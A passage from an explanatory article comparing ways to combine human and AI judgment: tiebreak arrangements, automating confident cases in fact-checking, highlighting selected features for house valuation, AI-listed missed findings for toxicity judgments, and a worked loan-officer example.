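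The tree requires a second person in a fifth to a half of cases. The comparison gives the advice arrangement no extra labour, so some of the tree's advantage may come from the additional person rather than from independence. Berger, Analytis and colleagues also built the trees from recorded judgments, and a tiebreaker who knows that a case is disputed might behave differently. Organisations could limit the burden by saving their best people for tiebreaks. People in the least accurate third gained 17 points over AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the ties.

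### Automating some cases and showing predictions in others

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment tested whether people should see the AI's prediction at all. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky begin by measuring V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability x that it is true. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Their estimates, from 1,501 people, include these:

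| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | Person who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

When the AI was fairly confident, people did worse than its prediction alone, because they moved too little towards it. Fitting the equation used for the radiologists gives a weight of 0.8 on the AI's prediction and 1.6 on the person's own information, when both should be about 1. Correcting the weight on people's own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the AI's prediction would add only 0.1.

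People also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true. This reduced effort had only a small effect on the quality of their own information.

The best policy was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to show people its prediction in the remaining cases. A second experiment with 2,000 people compared five policies:

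| Policy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People decide everything without predictions | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see every prediction | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough signals | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without predictions | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with predictions | 74.9% |

The AI alone would score 73.3%. In fact-checking, automation helped, but hiding the AI's prediction did not. For the radiologists, the best division of cases usually hid it. A plausible reason for the difference is that the radiologists' information overlapped more with the AI's. They read the same X-ray as CheXpert, while the fact-checkers' unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so there was little shared information to count twice.

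The benefit of involving people shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would be 86.4% accurate alone and 86.7% accurate under the best policy, in which people would decide 13.9% of cases. If people decided every case after seeing its predictions, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

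When the AI decides a case alone, nobody adds contextual information, and the AI may be confident precisely because it lacks a decisive fact, such as the broken leg. This drawback hardly shows up in fact-checking. Automation also requires calibrated probabilities, so someone has to keep collecting correct answers to check them against.

### Pointing to evidence instead of giving a verdict

An AI can also direct people to the facts that matter and leave the conclusion to them. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an AI that sees every feature of a case and shows a person only a few, chosen for that case.

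The result depends on whether the person considers why the AI chose those features. Suppose the AI can show one of two yes-or-no facts, and shows the first when the two match and the second when they differ. A "sophisticated" reader who knows this rule can work out both facts from the one shown, while a "naive" reader takes that fact at face value and learns nothing about the other. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, because the best designs for sophisticated readers are hard to compute and can badly mislead naive ones.

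They simulated a naive reader forming an impression of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, including their value. The loss is scaled so that a reader who sees nothing scores 1:

| Features shown | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| The same ten for every home | 0.39 |
| One chosen for each home | 0.39 |
| Ten chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 |

One well-chosen feature was about as useful as ten fixed ones, and ten chosen features beat all 43. However, the algorithm used each home's recorded value to choose what to show, so its choices could steer the reader towards the right answer. A real valuation tool wouldn't have that value. The simulation is therefore better evidence for tailoring the selection than for showing people less.

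Designers rarely know what private information a person has. But Guo and Spiess prove that, for sophisticated readers, the best design for someone with no private information also has the best worst-case result across all kinds of private information. This is because extra information can only reduce a sophisticated reader's expected squared error, so the worst case is a reader who has none.

The guarantee fails for naive readers. Suppose a new roof adds $20,000 to a home's value and damp takes $20,000 off. If a buyer knows about neither, the AI can leave out both and the buyer's estimate will still be right. But a naive buyer who has already noticed the roof will overestimate the value by $20,000 if the AI leaves out both. A sophisticated buyer would suspect that something offsets the roof's added value, since the AI didn't mention the roof.

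In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to list findings in a text that an existing recommendation had missed, and rewarded it only for findings that could improve on that recommendation. In their experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation based on one demographic group's ratings, and the majority view of all raters counted as correct. Accuracy was 60.9% with the list, 49.8% without it, and 48.2% with a direct prediction from a model that had more information to offer.

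The list helped people, as the ILIV-SHAP highlighting did in the house-price experiment, although an ideal reasoner would have gained nothing from it because everything in it was already in the text. However, the toxicity study used only 28 conversations, and the method discards rare findings, which may matter most. A cardiologist who tried the method on patient cases noticed that it had missed one patient's history of heart problems.

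### A loan officer and a credit file

Suppose a loan officer has interviewed an applicant, who mentioned a new job starting next month. An AI has the credit file, which shows two missed payments.

Training the AI on loans that officers misjudge makes sense if the officers' mistakes follow a stable pattern, such as approving too many people with irregular incomes, and if they would accept advice about those applicants. The lender needs many past loans to find such a pattern, and its records will be incomplete because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

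Separate judgments are attractive if officers tend to copy the AI's score but are accurate without it. They require a second officer to settle disputed cases. The second officer would need the interview notes, since otherwise that officer and the AI could outvote the only person who knows about the new job.

Automation suits a lender whose files are mostly clear-cut and whose interviews rarely change the outcome when the AI is confident. The lender can check how often interviews change the outcome by interviewing a random sample of the applicants whose cases the AI would decide alone. In unclear cases, an officer who hasn't read the file should probably see the AI's score, because most of the evidence behind it is new to them. An officer who has read the file might count the missed payments twice, once from the file and again through the score, and would do better to record a judgment before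 seeing the score.

Highlighting is most useful when the meaning of something in the file depends on what the applicant says. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants with two missed payments default. Half of the 100 missed the payments because of a single event, such as a hospital stay, and 4 of those 50 default, compared with 16 of the other 50. A lender that accepts a risk of up to 15% would refuse all 100 based on the file alone. If its officers asked why the payments were missed, it could lend to the 50 whose risk is 8%. Officers are more likely to ask if the missed payments are highlighted before the interview ends than if they see only a risk score of 20%.
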